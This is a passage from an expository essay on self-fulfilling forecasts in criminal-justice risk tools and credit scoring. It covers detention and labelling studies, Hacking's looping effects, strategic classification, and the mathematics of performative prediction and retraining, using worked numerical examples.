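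The case for a self-fulfilling forecast is stronger before trial. The same review found that pretrial detention increases offending after the detention ends. Humphries and colleagues suggest that this may be because detention leads to convictions. *Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes* (Koppel, Bergin and colleagues, 2022) compared defendants in New York City who appeared before judges with different tendencies to detain. Detention of any length raised the chance of a guilty plea by 23 percentage points and the chance of a conviction by 24. A high pretrial score could therefore lead to detention, then to a guilty plea and conviction, and then to further charges because of that conviction. But the evidence on the overall effect of detention is mixed. Green cites research in which detention did not reduce future crime, because a greater long-term tendency to offend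 offset the crimes it prevented at first.

### What happened at Virginia's cut-off

Most studies test either how scores affect sentences or how sentences affect crime. Stevenson and Doleac could test both together by comparing reoffending among people just above and just below the cut-off for a high classification. Those just above it were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven years. In this group, the high classification made reoffending less likely, so it was not self-fulfilling.

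A fall in new charges is easier to believe than a fall of 8 points. Only 6 in every 100 people went to jail or prison because they were above the cut-off. Even if all 6 would otherwise have faced a new charge, locking them up would explain only 6 points of the fall, and longer sentences for the others would have to explain the remaining 2. The average sentence rose by less than two months, so the true fall is probably smaller. When Stevenson and Doleac counted new convictions instead of charges, they found no statistically significant effect.

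The tool did not clearly reduce reoffending across the state either. The study's online appendix compares defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the tool was adopted, and estimates a rise of 0.8 percentage points in new felony convictions within three years, with a standard error of 0.5. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), finds no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

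The starting date of the follow-up period can also reverse the apparent effect of prison. Suppose a woman spends 30 months in prison and commits a new felony 10 months after leaving. If the follow-up lasts three years from sentencing, her label is 0, because she reoffended in month 40, and a forecast of high risk looks wrong. If it lasts three years from release, her label is 1 and the same forecast looks right. Counting from sentencing takes into account the crimes that prison prevented while she was held, whereas counting from release leaves out that benefit but still includes any harm that prison did.

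### How much of a tool's accuracy this could explain

The size of a self-fulfilling effect through prison is roughly

(increase in the chance of prison) × (effect of prison on reoffending).

Suppose that prison raised reoffending by 10 percentage points, which is more than the recent evidence suggests. At Virginia's cut-off, where the score changed the chance of incarceration by 6 points, the effect on reoffending would be 0.06 × 10, or 0.6 points. If judges had sent everyone above the cut-off to prison and nobody below it, the effect would be the full 10 points.

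The Virginia tool does not predict very well, so even moderate effects could matter. A randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac's more complex model, which used more information, reached only 59.1%. The Virginia score explains less than 2% of the variation in reoffending. Still, among people who were not sent to jail or prison, the reoffending rate was about 14 percentage points higher for the tenth with the highest scores than for the tenth with the lowest.

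Everyone in this comparison avoided custody, so prison sentences given after the scoring cannot have caused the 14-point gap. At least some of what the tool predicts is therefore more like membership of the violent group than like blue hair. This conclusion is open to doubt because judges chose whom to spare custody, perhaps for reasons that the files do not show. The score also counts earlier spells in jail or prison, so if those spells made people more likely to reoffend, the tool is partly detecting the effects of past sentences.

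### The price of a loan

A lender is most likely to make its own forecast of default come true by charging a higher interest rate. On a three-year loan of $10,000, raising the rate from 10% to 25% raises the monthly payment from about $323 to $398. The extra $75 could cause some borrowers to default who would otherwise have repaid.

To measure how the interest rate itself affects repayment, a lender would have to vary the rate at random among people who had already accepted the same offer. Comparing borrowers at high and low rates would not work, because the lender charged the higher rates to people it already considered riskier. Sending out offers at random rates would not be enough either, since the people who accept an expensive loan may be those with no better option.

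Suppose a lender offers loans at 25%, then surprises a random half of the people who accept by charging them only 10%. Of those who still pay 25%, 15% default, compared with 12% of those whose rate was cut. Among people who were offered 10% from the start, 9% default. The rate itself then accounts for 3 points of the 6-point difference between 15% and 9%, and only this part is self-fulfilling. The other 3 points come from differences between the people who accept a loan at 25% and those who accept one at 10%.

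Two of the natural experiments on credit records come close to such a test: Dinerstein and colleagues' study of paused student loans, and the deletion of small defaults in Chile. Neither found a clear effect on default, but they didn't measure how a higher interest rate affects default on the loan that carries it, where the effect is probably strongest.

### When a warning brings help

A forecast can also lead to action that prevents the predicted outcome, as when a college helps a student it expects to drop out. Northpointe designed COMPAS partly to support this kind of prevention. Besides the risk scores, it has a section on needs such as work, housing and drug treatment. The Wisconsin report said the scores should help identify people who would benefit from intervention.

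Suppose a tool estimates that each of 100 parolees has a 40% risk of reoffending, which is correct if they get no help. The parole agency finds them housing and drug treatment, and only 25 reoffend. The forecast now looks 15 points too high. If the agency judges the tool by its calibration, it may conclude that the tool exaggerates risk and stop offering the help that lowered reoffending. A harmful response can also make a wrong forecast look accurate. If the tool gives people a 50% risk when their actual risk is 30%, and the agency responds by sending them to a prison that raises their risk to 50%, the forecast will look perfectly calibrated.

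Help and harm can also cancel out. If 60 of the 100 parolees receive help that lowers their risk to 25%, and the other 40 go back to prison and then reoffend at a rate of 62.5%, then 15 + 25 = 40 parolees reoffend. The tool's forecast of 40% matches the overall rate, even though it is wrong for both groups.

Some decisions based on a score change what officials record without changing what people do. The Wisconsin court lists drug testing and electronic monitoring among the conditions a score may inform. If a parole officer tests people with high scores every week and people with low scores every three months, the officer will catch more drug use in the first group even if both groups use drugs equally often. A label that counts any return to prison, including one for a failed drug test, will then make the high scores look more accurate. Closer supervision may also discourage drug use, and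 we can't tell from the number of failed tests alone which effect is larger.

### A forecast for each sentence

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen conclude that a tool should give at least two forecasts for each defendant, one for after prison and one for an alternative such as probation or community service. If both forecasts are 60%, the judge can be more confident that the risk does not depend on the sentence. If they are 50% after prison and 30% on probation, the judge can see that prison may create part of the risk, and the defendant's lawyer can use this to challenge the sentence. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call their wider aim "explainability-in-context", which means understanding how a tool affects the people and institutions around it as well as how it calculates a score.

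Khosrowi and van Basshuysen hold that developers have a duty to work towards such forecasts and should be held responsible for harm that results if they do not. They consider the objection that this demands too much, since the research would be expensive, companies might give up on the tools, and courts would then lose the benefits, which could include keeping low-risk people out of prison. They reply that courts may use a tool before it meets the standard. Judges without tools also make predictions that can be self-fulfilling, and a tool's effects may be easier to trace than those of a judge's private opinion.

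Virginia supports the last point, because its cut-off was written down and researchers could compare people on either side of it. They could not have done this with a judge's hunch. But the reply doesn't make clear what a judge should do with existing tools. If a tool gives only one number, and nobody knows which sentence it applies to, a judge choosing between prison and probation does not know how to use it.

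The forecasts would also be hard to produce. A developer can estimate the effect of prison for defendants whom some judges imprison and others release, because chance decides which judge they get. Defendants whom every judge would imprison offer no such comparison, so a developer would have to extrapolate how they would behave on probation from people who alarmed judges less. Even at the cut-off, where the comparison was close to ideal, Stevenson and Doleac could not measure the effect on reoffending precisely with about 9,400 scored cases. A separate forecast for every defendant under every sentence would require far more data, or stronger assumptions about which defendants are alike.

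## How people respond to being classified

Prison and interest rates change what people can do. People may also behave differently because they know how an institution classifies them. A man with a felony conviction may stop applying for jobs that ask about criminal records. A woman who knows that a bank refuses anyone with a credit score below 620 may look for a quick way to reach 620. Such responses can make a forecast more or less accurate.

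### Hacking's moving targets

In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes what he calls the *looping effect*. Experts classify people as a certain kind, and the people change in response. The experts' description no longer quite fits them, so the experts revise it, and the process starts again.

Hacking's main case is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in unhappy patients, who at first had the symptoms their doctors expected, with two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the larger number to the standard symptoms, and therapists encouraged patients to produce more personalities. Psychiatrists also came to believe that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, and patients then recovered memories of abuse. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never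 be bars for "splits", as people with the diagnosis were called, in the way that there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

Hacking separates two claims about this history. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers in the diagnosis reject this because they think doctors in 1955 missed the cases, and sceptics because they think there were no real cases in 1985 either. The second claim is that nobody in 1955 experienced themselves as a multiple, or dealt with family and employers as one, but by 1985 people did. Both sides can accept this second claim, and it is enough for the looping effect. Hacking thinks the first kind of claim is false for high-functioning autism, since such people existed before 1950, but that the second kind is true.

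Credit is more like autism in this respect. People failed to repay debts long before credit scores existed, but they could not think of themselves as having a bad score or spend months trying to raise it.

In an earlier book, *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking had called categories that affect their members in this way *interactive kinds*. He contrasted them with *indifferent kinds* such as electrons, which behave the same whatever physicists call them. Tsou (2025) points out in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People* that if every classification keeps changing the people it covers, no classification of people can support reliable predictions about them.

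### Whether feedback prevents prediction

Several philosophers reject that conclusion. Khalidi argues that interactive kinds also exist outside the human world. Dog breeders, for example, decide what a breed should look like and mate the dogs that come closest, so the breed changes to fit the description, but vets can still predict a good deal about a dog from its breed. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, likewise argues that feedback does not rule out human kinds being natural kinds. She also doubts that Hacking has shown that the classification itself causes the changes.

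Tsou accepts that classifying people nearly always affects them, but distinguishes this effect, called *classificatory feedback*, from looping. A diagnosis of depression changes a patient's life without necessarily changing what depression is or how doctors recognise it. Looping requires many people in a category to change in similar ways, and by enough that experts have to revise the category.

The direction of the changes matters because opposite changes can cancel out. In a hypothetical case, a bank tells 1,000 borrowers that it has classed them as subprime, and 200 of them would have defaulted if it had said nothing. The news alarms 50 of those 200 into catching up on their payments, but discourages 50 of the other 800, who stop paying. The label has changed the outcome for 100 people, but there are still 200 defaults, so a forecast of 20% is as well calibrated as before.

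Tsou's main examples of stable human kinds are biological. Infants with the inherited disorder PKU need a diet low in one amino acid, and the diet works regardless of how the diagnosis affects the family. Loan default has no such biological basis, so these examples give little reason to think that credit categories are stable. A lender has to measure whether borrowers' reactions cancel out or add up.

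Feedback can also stabilise a category, as when lenders charge "bad risks" higher interest rates and so push some of them into default. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, discusses this stabilising feedback and argues that the real difficulty with such kinds is understanding and predicting their patterns of change and stability. On this view, years of accurate forecasts are weak evidence that the accuracy will last, because it may depend on an unnoticed arrangement, such as employers' access to criminal records, and could disappear if the law changed.

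### What a felony record does

Criminologists have a similar idea, labelling theory, which holds that officially punishing people as criminals tends to make them commit more crime. *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?* traces it to Frank Tannenbaum, who wrote that the process of making a criminal is one of "tagging, defining, identifying, segregating". To test the theory, researchers need to compare people who did similar things but received different labels.

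In Florida, a judge who sentences someone to probation for a felony may withhold the formal finding of guilt, known as adjudication. The person then keeps all civil rights and may lawfully tell an employer that they have no felony conviction. This allows a comparison between people on probation who were formally labeled felons and those who were not. In *Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism*, Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues (2007) followed 95,919 people whom Florida courts put on probation between 2000 and 2002. Judges had withheld adjudication for about 60% of them. Within two years of sentencing, 19% of the whole group had a new felony conviction, and those who had been formally labeled felons were significantly more likely to have one.

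But judges chose whom to label, and they presumably more often labeled people who seemed likely to reoffend. *Race, Ethnicity, Threat and the Labeling of Convicted Felons* (Bontrager, Bales and Chiricos, 2005) found that judges were also less likely to withhold the label from Black defendants. Chiricos and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of offenders and counties, but could not adjust for what a judge saw in court and left out of the file.

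Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, avoided much of this problem by using two sudden changes in Harris County, Texas. Courts there often offer first-time defendants a deferral. The defendant admits guilt and, after successfully completing a period of supervision similar to probation, has the case dismissed without a conviction. Deferral is a form of *diversion*, which also includes dismissing a case outright.

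The first change came on 1 September 1994, when a new penal code required probation before prison for minor drug and property felonies. Prosecutors could no longer threaten to imprison people who broke a deferral agreement, so they offered fewer. The second came in November 2007, when voters narrowly rejected a plan for a larger jail. The courts, which critics had blamed for overcrowding, immediately began to divert more people. Whether defendants got a felony record therefore depended partly on when their case was handled.

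Most defendants would have received the same treatment on either side of the date, so the researchers had to scale up the difference in outcomes:

effect of diversion = (jump in reconviction) ÷ (jump in diversion).

For example, if the share diverted falls by 24 percentage points and the share later reconvicted rises by 7.2 points, diversion lowers reconviction by 7.2 ÷ 0.24 = 30 points among people whose diversion depended on the date. This assumes nothing else relevant changed on that date. The researchers checked this by looking at other felony defendants, whose chance of diversion had not changed, and found no change in their later behaviour.

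| | 1994 reform | 2007 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share diverted | −24 points | +18 points |
| Usual alternative to diversion | Conviction and probation | Conviction and a sentence of incarceration |
| Effect of diversion on having a new conviction within ten years | Slightly more than −30 points | −26 points |
| Effect on employment rate | +18 points | +15 points (not statistically significant) |
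| Effect on total earnings over ten years | +$85,365 | +$41,437 (not statistically significant) |

Diversion cut the chance of reconviction nearly in half in both cases. Differences in time in custody do not seem to explain this. After the 1994 reform, people with and without deferrals spent similar amounts of time in custody over the first five years. After the 2007 vote, the two groups' totals evened out within 19 weeks.

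There is better evidence that the felony record was responsible. Repeat offenders, who already had a felony record, did not benefit from diversion. Among first-time defendants, diversion raised employment by 70% to 82% in industries that hire few people with felony convictions, such as finance and health care, but by only 15% to 28% in industries that hire more of them, such as construction. The benefits for the 1994 group were still growing after twenty years, which is hard to attribute only to the deterrent threat of punishment for the original offence, because that threat ends with the deferral and successful deferrals lasted less than three years on average.

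The effect is large enough to raise some doubt. Only about 40% of the 1994 deferrals ended successfully, and people who failed could still be convicted. If a permanently clean record explained the whole effect, then for about 30 of every 40 people who kept one, a felony record would have led to a new conviction. Either a temporary reprieve also helped, perhaps by letting people find work, or the true effect is smaller. Still, the two experiments gave similar results 13 years apart, and Humphries and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they compared conviction with dismissal in Virginia.

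A fall in convictions could also mean that the authorities paid less attention to people without a record. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel found that jail bookings fell too, but police decide whom to book. *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime* instead uses people's own reports of their offending. It compares 31 people first convicted between their 19th and 27th birthdays with 239 who had no conviction by then. The convicted group reported more offending between ages 27 and 32, even after the researchers adjusted for offending between 15 and 18. But they did not adjust for offending in the years between, and a person who was committing more crimes at 22 was more likely both to be convicted and to offend at 30.

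The American studies differ on whom the label harms most. In Florida, the association between the label and reoffending was stronger for women, white people and those with no conviction before the age of 30. Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend* suggests that these people had more to lose. In Texas, diversion helped young Black men with a misdemeanour record the most. The Texas result is more convincing, because Florida's judges may have had different reasons for labelling different groups.

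Mueller-Smith and Schnepel also predicted each defendant's risk from age, sex, race and earlier misdemeanours. Diversion roughly halved the gap in reconvictions between defendants at the 90th percentile of predicted risk and those in the middle. A tool that rated the first group as much riskier would have been accurate for defendants who were convicted, but about half of the difference depended on their being convicted rather than diverted.

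These findings fit Hacking's theory only loosely. Hacking mentions a rival view that treatments rather than ideas change people, and the Texas evidence on jobs suggests that employers' reactions mattered at least as much as how defendants saw themselves. In Tsou's terms this is feedback without looping, since felons' behavior didn't require anyone to redefine "felon".

### A cut-off as a game

Loan applicants can change much of what a lender sees, though a defendant cannot undo a conviction. Computer scientists study such changes under the name *strategic classification*. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes the standard model, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. It is a game in which the institution moves first by publishing a rule. Each person then changes their features if the gain from passing outweighs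 the effort or expense of doing so.

If x is a person's original score, x′ the score they present and t the cut-off, their payoff is

(gain if x′ ≥ t, otherwise 0) − (cost per point) × |x′ − x|.

A lender announces that it will accept anyone with a score of at least 620. A loan is worth $500 to each applicant, and raising a score costs $10 a point. Applicants will therefore pay for up to 500 ÷ 10 = 50 points, so everyone who starts at 570 or above will reach the cut-off (assuming that someone at exactly 570, who breaks even, goes ahead). If the extra points have no effect on repayment, the lender now accepts people it meant to refuse.

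Its best reply is to raise the cut-off by the same 50 points, to 670.

| Original score | Cost of reaching 620 | Accepted at 620? | Cost of reaching 670 | Accepted at 670? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | $600 | No | $1,100 | No |
| 570 | $500 | Yes | $1,000 | No |
| 600 | $200 | Yes | $700 | No |
| 620 | $0 | Yes | $500 | Yes |
| 650 | $0 | Yes | $200 | Yes |
| 670 | $0 | Yes | $0 | Yes |

With the higher cut-off, the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted all along, those whose original scores were at least 620. But some of them now have to spend money raising their scores, on top of paying interest on their loans. If there are ten applicants at every score, the 500 people between 620 and 669 spend a total of $127,500 to prove what the lender could already have learned from their original scores.

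The solution also depends on everyone facing the same cost. Raising a score may be cheap for someone whose parents can pay off a credit card and expensive for someone working two jobs. If each point costs $5, an applicant can add up to 100 points, so someone who starts at 570 can reach 670 and get the loan. If each point costs $20, the limit is 25 points, and the lender refuses an applicant who starts at 640 and reaches only 665, even though she is the better risk, because she had less help raising her score.

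Podimata notes that most of this research assumes that the institution knows people's gains and costs, and that people know the rule. In practice, applicants seldom know exactly how a lender decides. Secrecy can discourage gaming, but it also prevents honest applicants from finding out what they need to change. Even with full information, whether an institution can learn a good rule depends on how the cost of changing is calculated. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal rules for costs that depend only on the difference between a value assigned to a person's final features and one assigned to their starting features, such as a cost of $10 for each point added to a score. They proved that, for costs in general, learning a good rule can be impossible.

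Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, consider these reactions harder to deal with than the effect of loan prices. A lender could account for the price by forecasting default separately at each interest rate. That does not help if applicants change their payment patterns to suit the model, because those patterns may no longer relate to default as they did in the old data.

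### Gaming and improvement

The lender was right to raise its cut-off only because the extra points had no effect on repayment. Podimata calls such a change *gaming* and gives the example of opening more credit cards to raise a score. *Improvement* also changes the outcome, as when a student becomes a better candidate by studying harder for an admissions test.

In the example, suppose the 500 applicants who score between 570 and 619 have a default rate of 20%, compared with 10% for people at or just above 620. If all 500 raise their scores to 620 by gaming, 100 of them will default, but if they do it by paying off debts and now resemble the people above them, only 50 will. In both cases, the lender at first sees an unusual number of applicants with a score of exactly 620. Raising the cut-off to 670 would be a mistake in the second case, because people below 620 could no longer gain by improving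 and the lender would turn away 500 customers who had become safer in response to its own rule.

Old data cannot show whether changing a trait that predicts default would change the default rate. A lender's records might show that 9% of borrowers with low credit card balances defaulted, compared with 21% of those with high balances, with 500 borrowers in each group. One explanation is that large card payments leave people with too little money for other debts. If so, paying down all the high balances would lower that group's default rate to 9%.

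Another explanation is that half of the 1,000 borrowers are careful with money and half are not. Careful people default at 5% and careless ones at 25%, whatever their balances, but 80% of careful people keep low balances and only 20% of careless people do. The low-balance group contains 400 careful people and 100 careless ones, of whom 20 + 25 = 45 default, or 9%. The high-balance group contains 100 careful people and 400 careless ones, of whom 5 + 100 = 105 default, or 21%. These rates are the same as before, but now paying down a balance doesn't make anyone less likely to default. If the lender rewarded low balances and every borrower kept one, 150 would still default, whereas the first explanation predicts 90.

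A model can use card balances to forecast default under either explanation if people don't react to it. But a lender choosing a rule that people will react to needs to know how changing their balances affects repayment. Podimata describes research that accounts for this by dividing features into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and proxies, which don't. In Kehrenberg and colleagues' example of a proxy, a family learns that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success, and buys more books. They connect such cases to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

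To find out, the lender could offer a random half of its high-balance borrowers help with paying down their cards, then compare how many in each half later default on their other loans. The help would have to leave those borrowers with the same amount of cash each month, or the lender could mistake the effect of extra money for the effect of a lower balance.

Even a good experiment may not predict what happens after the lender publishes its rule, because people can change the same feature in different ways. People in the experiment paid down their credit cards over a year. An applicant who needs a low balance by Friday can borrow money from her brother, pay off the card, get the loan and then run the card up again to repay him. She meets the rule on the day she applies, but ends up owing as much as before, plus the new loan.

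## What happens when a model is retrained on outcomes it has influenced

When a lender's forecasts stop matching what borrowers do, the lender usually retrains the model on more recent loans. But those borrowers paid interest rates that the old model helped to set, and some paid down credit cards to raise their scores. The new model learns from these effects and then influences the data used to train the next one. How strongly outcomes respond to the model largely determines whether repeated retraining eventually produces a stable model, and whether that model forecasts well.

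Economists argued about a version of this problem long before machine learning. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still be correct if the outcome responds continuously to it. Suppose that 10% of borrowers default if a bank publishes a forecast of 0%, and 60% default if it publishes a forecast of 100%. The first forecast is too low and the second too high, so if the default rate changes without jumps, some forecast in between must be correct. If the rate rises in a straight line, that forecast is 20%.

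### Stable and optimal models

These economists considered a single forecast of a single number. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies the same question for models that make a separate forecast for each person. Its main tool is the *distribution map*, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's settings, such as the weight it gives to an applicant's income, and D(θ) is the population of cases and outcomes that results from using the model with those settings. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

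Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its *performative risk*, which is its average error on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on that case. The settings θ appear twice because changing them changes both the forecasts and the outcomes.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it produces. In symbols, its settings θ_PS satisfy

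θ_PS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS).

Retraining such a model gives the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model faces its own data:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the distribution map depends only on the model currently in use, so using the same model again always produces the same distribution of data. This is a large simplification for credit, where a borrower who defaulted because of last year's interest rate still has the default on file this year.

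### A coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Each coin has a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θX, but the actual chance is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

μ is the part of the bias that does not depend on the forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. For a lender, heads could be a missed payment, X = +1 could mark borrowers with a past default, and ε could be the effect of charging them more.

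In one example, μ and ε are both 0.2, and the first model has θ = 0, so it gives every coin a 50% chance of heads. Coins with X = +1 then land heads 70% of the time, so retraining gives θ = 0.2. Once the retrained model is in use, its higher forecast raises that rate to 74%, and retraining again gives θ = 0.24. In general, each new θ is μ + ε × (the old θ).

| Model in use | Forecast for X = +1 | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
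|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| θ = 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| θ = 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
| θ = 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% | 0.188 |
| Stable model, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining converges to the value that satisfies θ = μ + εθ, which is μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.6, or about 0.333. The model at that optimum makes forecasts that are off by nearly 7 percentage points, yet its average error is lower than that of the stable model, whose forecasts are exactly right.

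The reason is that average squared error has two parts. If p is the actual chance of heads, the error is

p(1 − p) + (forecast − p)².

The first part comes from the coin's unpredictability, which even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. For the stable model, it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the second part is zero. For the optimal model, the first part falls to 0.179 and the second rises to only 0.004. The optimal model's exaggeration makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A lender that minimised performative risk in this way would overstate the risk of people with past defaults, charge them more, and get a lower average error because more of them would miss payments.

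If forecasts lead to help rather than higher prices, ε is negative. With ε = −0.2, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168, which alternate above and below the stable point of 0.167. The optimum, 0.143, is now less extreme than the stable point, because a more extreme forecast would move the coins closer to even odds.

A lender can check whether its model is stable by fitting a new model to outcomes collected while the old one was in use and seeing whether it differs from the old one. This check can't establish whether the model is optimal, because those outcomes don't show what would happen under any other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data never give a reason to doubt the model. At the stable point in the coin example, a developer would see forecasts of 75% and outcomes of 75%, but couldn't tell from the records that the forecast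 itself had added 5 of those 75 points.

### When retraining settles down

If outcomes change abruptly in response to forecasts, there may be no stable model. An abstract example from Perdomo and colleagues can be illustrated with a college that helps every student whose forecast risk of dropping out is at least 50%. Students stay if they get help and drop out if they don't. A forecast of 100% therefore leads to no dropouts, so retraining gives a forecast of 0%. The college then withdraws its help, everyone drops out, and retraining gives 100% again. The forecast with the lowest squared error is exactly 50%. At that forecast every student gets help and stays, so the forecast is 50 percentage points too high for each of them.

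Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe the same problem with forecasts of Covid-19 cases that prompt social distancing. They propose making one forecast for each possible response. The college's model would forecast a dropout risk of 0% with help and 100% without it, and both forecasts would be correct whatever the college decided. This gives a mathematical reason for Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's proposal that risk tools should make a forecast for each possible sentence. The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome through that decision alone. If students also became discouraged on hearing that the college expected them to fail, the forecasts would have to account for that effect too.

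When responses are gradual, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the model's influence is small enough. Their condition compares three quantities. The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. They measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one population into the other, counting how many cases have to move and how far. The *strong convexity* γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curve bends upwards around its lowest point. The *smoothness* constant, written L here, is an upper limit on how much the slope of the error curve changes when the data or the settings move by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

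ε < γ/L.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εL/γ. When the error curves sharply, a small shift in the data moves the best settings only a little. In the coin example, γ and L are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and the distance from the stable value of 0.25 starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.05, 0.01 and then 0.002. If the error also changes no faster than some rate K as the data change, every stable model lies within 2Kε/γ of every optimal one, so a stable model is close to the best available when the model's influence is weak.

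If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues show this with an example in which the error is a straight line rather than a curve. The model's setting θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the error is proportional to the current outcome multiplied by the new θ. If θ is 1, the outcome is slightly positive, so the error is lowest at θ = −1. Switching to −1 makes the outcome slightly negative, and the error is then lowest at θ = 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, because a sloping straight line is always lowest at one end of the range.

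Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining with the credit records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. They assumed that people would adjust three of the ten recorded features to lower their predicted risk: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. These adjustments did not affect whether anyone defaulted, so all of them were gaming. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the adjustments were small, but never converged when they were large. A second method, which moved the model a small step each round instead of refitting it completely, also converged when the adjustments were small. None of these simulations met the theorem's condition for that method, so the condition is not necessary for convergence.

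The simulated people all adjusted gradually, whereas the applicants in the earlier cut-off game either raised their scores to exactly 620 or did nothing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that models with perfectly rational applicants, like the cut-off game, can have stable points if every applicant responds strategically, but lose them if even a small share do not. Stability in such a model is weak evidence about real applicants, because some of them will never have heard of the cut-off.

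When a model strongly influences outcomes, a stable model is hard to find even where one exists. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is then "PPAD-hard", meaning at least as hard as a class of problems that includes finding equilibria in games. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving these problems.

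### The part of the outcome that does not depend on the model

A lender that dominates its market, or a court, may well have a strong influence on the outcomes it predicts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still find something useful, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. When a model h is in use, Hardt assumes that the average outcome for people with characteristics x is

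α f*(x) + β h(x).

The function f* is the *stable signal*, α > 0 is its weight, and β is the strength of the feedback from the model. In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long people watch a video, f* might be the video's quality, and β is positive because the platform more prominently displays videos it expects people to watch longer.

Squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the average outcome. Retraining therefore replaces the current model, f_t, with

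f_{t+1} = α f* + β f_t.

A stable model satisfies f = α f* + β f, which gives

f = [α/(1 − β)] f*.

The coin example has the same form if we measure forecasts from 50% and replace α f* with μX and β with ε.

Suppose a lender forecasts how many days late a borrower's payments will be in a year. The stable signal is 10 for Ana and 20 for Ben, and its weight α is 0.5, so they would be 5 and 10 days late if the forecasts had no effect. For each day of lateness it forecasts, the lender charges enough extra to make the borrower another 0.8 days late, so β = 0.8. The lender's first model ranks the two borrowers in the wrong order.

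| | Forecast for Ana | Forecast for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 30 days | 10 days |
| After one retraining | 29 | 18 |
| After two | 28.2 | 24.4 |
| After three | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Stable model | 25 | 50 |

By the third retraining, the ranking is right. The stable model's forecasts are also accurate, because Ben pays 50 days late once the lender uses them. But only 10 of those days come from the stable part of the outcome, and the other 40 come from the lender's response to its own forecast.

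If β is exactly 1, there is no stable model, and each retraining adds another 5 days to Ana's forecast and 10 to Ben's. If β is larger than 1, the forecasts grow faster and faster. Hardt's remedy is *regularisation*, which adds a penalty of δ times the square of the forecast to the error that the model minimises. If m is the average outcome, the best forecast a now minimises

(a − m)² + δa²,

which gives a = m/(1 + δ). The penalty shrinks every forecast by the same factor, and the update rule becomes

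f_{t+1} = (α f* + β f_t)/(1 + δ).

This converges to α/(1 + δ − β) times f* when β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A lender can therefore make retraining converge for feedback of any strength by choosing a large enough δ. Statisticians normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in its training data, but here the penalty limits the model's influence on the next round.

With β = 1.2 and δ = 1, the forecasts settle at 6.25 days late for Ana and 12.5 for Ben, which ranks them correctly. But when the lender uses these forecasts, Ana pays 12.5 days late and Ben 25, twice as late as forecast. Hardt accepts that strong feedback preserves the ranking of cases but not the absolute numbers. A ranking may be enough for a lender that wants to fund its best hundred applicants, but setting an interest rate or telling a judge that a defendant has a 20% chance of reoffending requires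 accurate numbers.

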